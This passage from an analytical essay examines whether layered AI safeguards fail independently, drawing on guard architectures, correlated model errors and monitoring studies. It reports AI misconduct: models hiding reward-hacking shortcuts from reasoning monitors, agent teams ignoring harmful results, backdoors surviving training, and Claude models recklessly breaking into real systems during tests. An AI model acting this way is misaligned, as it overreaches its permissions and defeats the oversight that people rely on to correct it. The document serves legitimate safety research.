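A company with plentiful resources can both add layers and strengthen each one, but a company with a fixed number of safety researchers has to choose between building several layers and strengthening one. Three layers that each miss 1 attack in 10 are as good as one layer that misses 1 in 1,000, but only if the three fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the single layer is better. But if a company relies on one layer and has overestimated it, no other layer can catch the attacks it misses. The choice therefore depends on whether the company has better evidence for the strength of one layer or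 for the independence of several.

### Guarding AI with simpler systems

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialize in dependable computer systems, propose a design that uses both. They draw directly on aircraft certification.

They begin by explaining that regulators can certify flight software because engineers examine its design as well as test it. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. If they have also examined the design and have strong grounds to believe that it contains few or no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure. On that basis, 10,000 hours of testing can justify a first year in which a new fleet flies 100,000 hours, and that year's experience then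 helps to justify the next.

The prior confidence comes from understanding how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands machine learning well enough to have that confidence. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until a system performs well on its examples, but engineers have no strong method for showing that it will also behave well in other cases. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI part and surround it with "guards", simpler systems that engineers can build and certify in the conventional way.

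If a drone flown by AI is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, conventional systems can act as a guard. A navigation system can detect that the drone is about to leave, and a guidance system can override the AI. The safety case then rests on the guard, so nobody has to multiply the guard's failure probability by the AI's. The guard also holds up better against an adversary than a stack of weak layers does, because even an AI trying to leave the airspace would fail, provided it could not tamper with the guard or its inputs.

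Guards also work well where an AI's output is easy to check. A conventional tool can often verify a schedule or a computer program, regardless of how the AI produced it.

The approach is harder to apply when the guard needs AI to perceive the world. If a self-driving car's guard relies on the car's own perception system to locate pedestrians, it will miss any pedestrian that the system misses, which is a common-mode failure. A separate guard with simple sensors and emergency braking avoids this, but it is crude. Forward collisions are only part of the problem, and one US study sorted accidents into 37 categories. Passengers may also find a guard unacceptable if it brakes abruptly for harmless objects.

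Extra sensors don't necessarily solve the problem. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else as it switched between sensors and as their readings changed, and it never determined her path. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the car's method of combining sensors was particularly poor. Better methods now exist, but nobody knows how to certify them.

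Another option is to use two different AI perception systems and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby call this reasoning simplistic, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any developer's test set would have included such a case.

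They would still use diverse AI layers, but for a more modest purpose, which they take from nuclear power. A plant's control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system guarantees a safe stop. Only the shutdown system has to provide the required level of assurance. The other two reduce the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

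In a car, the main AI might take an object for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A conventional backup would brake hard at the last moment. A second AI system that treated every unidentified object as an obstacle could change lanes earlier. If both AI systems fail together, the conventional backup still prevents a crash by stopping the car abruptly, as long as it covers that hazard.

General-purpose AI is harder to guard because its builders don't know what people will use it for. When a chatbot rewrites an essay, a guard may be unable to tell whether the user is improving their own English or plagiarizing. Developers often build "guardrails" into the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these can help, but it is difficult to argue that the guardrails are independent, because they rely on the same interpretation of the situation as the rest of the model. Bloomfield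 and Rushby prefer external checks, though they expect only weak assurance from checks that also need AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby also do not expect developers to make guards unnecessary by fixing faults as they appear. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults that each strike once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults that each strike once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen practically all of its faults, while the second's will have seen about 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI failures resemble the second case.

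Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards infeasible for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all tasks. Their method is therefore best suited to narrow uses with a clear safety limit, and least suited to the systems that most worry many AI safety writers. They also object that developers speak of existential risk but rely on red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave. They suggest that such a risk might call for a failure rate of 1 in a trillion. In an early 2025 evaluation they cite, the best model failed 26% of its tests.

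Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Downer that testing cannot establish independence at anything near that level. They think it can still support modest confidence in independence and reveal signs that safeguards fail together.

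## Do AI safeguards fail independently?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai imagine ten layered safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the techniques fail independently, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 1 time in 10, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes, and the shared-cause formula shows that a little sharing removes most of the benefit. Suppose a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten at once:

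0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01 + 0.00000000003

The stack of ten techniques now fails about 1 time in 100, so a single technique with that failure rate would work as well. Seven of the ten add almost nothing, because a stack of three would fail about 1.07 times in 100.

Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to finding out which AI safety techniques fail together. They take seven techniques and ask which of seven failure modes could defeat each one, but they don't estimate the shared fraction.

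### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

All seven techniques try to make the AI itself safe, mostly through training:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has an AI do the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments, in the hope that it will outdo the supervisor.
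- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the internal activity that goes with concepts such as honesty, and alters it.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined work.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

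| Failure mode | Techniques exposed to it |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
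| Training on a narrow bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are the cheap techniques that fit how developers already train models, and they share five of the seven failure modes. RLHF differs from the other two only in avoiding collusion, because people do the rating. Combining these techniques may therefore add little protection. Dung and Mai cite some experimental support for this worry. Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, in a model. RLHF, training on good examples and training against attacks did not reliably remove it, even when used together.

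Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering. A model that is faking good behavior might have learned to fool representation engineering before anyone applied it, but debate could expose the model. Representation engineering works despite extreme abilities, collusion, broad misbehavior from narrow training, and tasks that are hard to judge, all of which could defeat debate. Neither method works when generalization is poor. Dung and Mai overlook this in their discussion when they describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to early deception.

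This pair has little redundancy in the aircraft sense. For five of the seven failure modes, only one of the two techniques works, so the other offers no backup if it fails. The techniques may also be hard to combine. Debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its good behavior in the same process, but developers now mostly add the good behavior later.

In their published table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as free of early deception and collusion, but they write in the text that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. The 2025 preprint has the same inconsistency. This affects their conclusion that iterated amplification is promising, which they base on its having so few failure modes. It has two in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four if early deception and collusion are counted.

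The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A failure mode only makes failure possible, so two techniques can share one and still fail on different occasions. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is. It leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently. Developers rely heavily on those layers, so the overlap among the seven techniques isn't enough to determine how well a company's full set of safeguards would hold up.

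### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Many safeguards use one AI model to check another. Researchers can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, at least on questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

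This measure covers only questions that both models miss, so it doesn't show how often two models fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a score that covers every question. The score is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it rises as their mistakes overlap. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Stronger models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of the trend.

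Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders favored models that made mistakes like their own. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses. In a panel of ten judges, built from five small models with two styles of prompt, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

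10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

They then tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At that ratio, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge would therefore catch fewer than half of the first one's errors.

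Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a larger group fails. If three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, all three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of difficult math problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method of voting or choosing among the 67 answers could have solved those 17. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few joint failures, and Chen's interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

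Programs written by AI tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson found with programs written by students. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents write 48 programs from the same missile-defense specification and found substantial common-mode failure. In a separate study by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently.

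These experiments make independence a poor default assumption for AI checkers, even when the models come from different companies. But they mostly measure ordinary errors, and a model's errors on exam questions may not predict which harmful plans it would miss. Training methods can overlap too. Goel and colleagues point to evidence that "unlearning", which developers proposed as a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, works much like training the model to refuse. A developer who uses both might therefore have closer to one layer of protection than two.

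### Safeguards that weaken one another

Adding a safeguard can also make the existing ones less reliable, as Sagan argued about guards at nuclear sites.

Developers commonly penalize a model in training for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. They also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty also affected the written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

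A reader who caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would still have missed 11.2% of all shortcuts at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the suspicious features track the number of shortcuts, the number missed roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

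Adding more agents can also reduce how much each one checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so the finished program showed which one they had favored.

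With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program. When they found a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Lack of ability can't explain the gap, because the same model did better alone.

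Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. On the sepsis task, adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped with most of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

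A third possible interaction appears in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

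Two safeguards failed in those tests, the containment and the models' own restraint. The statement about the simulation may link the two failures, though this is an inference and not Anthropic's finding. If the models held back less because they believed nothing real was at stake, the testers had weakened the models' restraint in every test that included the statement. That would do no harm while the containment worked. Once it failed, the models' restraint was the next barrier, and the models were still acting on a false description of where they were. They might have been just as reckless without the statement, and running the same tasks with and without it would show how much the belief mattered.

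### Safeguards that work differently

The best evidence for partial independence comes from safeguards that use different mechanisms. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One was a filter with fixed rules, and four were AI judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards were supposed to block.

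| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter and AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The filter and the judge together did about as well as multiplying their miss rates predicts. For the two AI judges, the shared-cause formula gives a β of about 0.46, so nearly half of each judge's misses behaved as if they came from a shared cause. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

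Yang also found that improving one safeguard may not improve the stack. Extra rules cut the filter's misses by about a fifth, but they caught nothing that groups of three AI judges had let through. A safeguard that fails independently can still be weak. In an area its rules were not written for, the filter missed about half of the actions it should have blocked.

These results come from fixed test cases, so they don't address the objection that an adversary will look for actions that every layer misses. Only seven actions got past both the rule filter and the AI judge shown here, too few to rule out a modest link between their failures. Yang ran a statistical test meant to establish independence, and the filter-judge pairs did not pass it.

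Giving safeguards different information also helps. In the Gemini training run, the penalty made the model's reasoning less informative, but Google could still detect the silent shortcuts from features of the solutions. Bloomfield and Rushby want a self-driving car's guard to have its own sensors for a similar reason.

Mixing stronger and weaker models may bring some of the same benefit. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small, freely available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

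A person checking an AI's work may fail more independently of it than a second AI model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But the value of a human check depends on how often the person misses what the AI misses, which neither figure measures.

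A safeguard that refers difficult cases to a person also depends on someone being there to decide them. One of Yang's AI judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as caught, and 9.8% if they don't.

People outside the developer are less likely to share its assumptions. For one of Yang's test sets, someone who had not worked on the safeguard's published reports relabeled 224 cases without seeing the original labels, and disagreed with 31 of them. The disagreements gave the researchers a reason to discard those cases, though they don't show who was right. Outsiders still need their own information, because an evaluator who takes a developer's word that a test has no internet connection will be wrong if the developer is mistaken.
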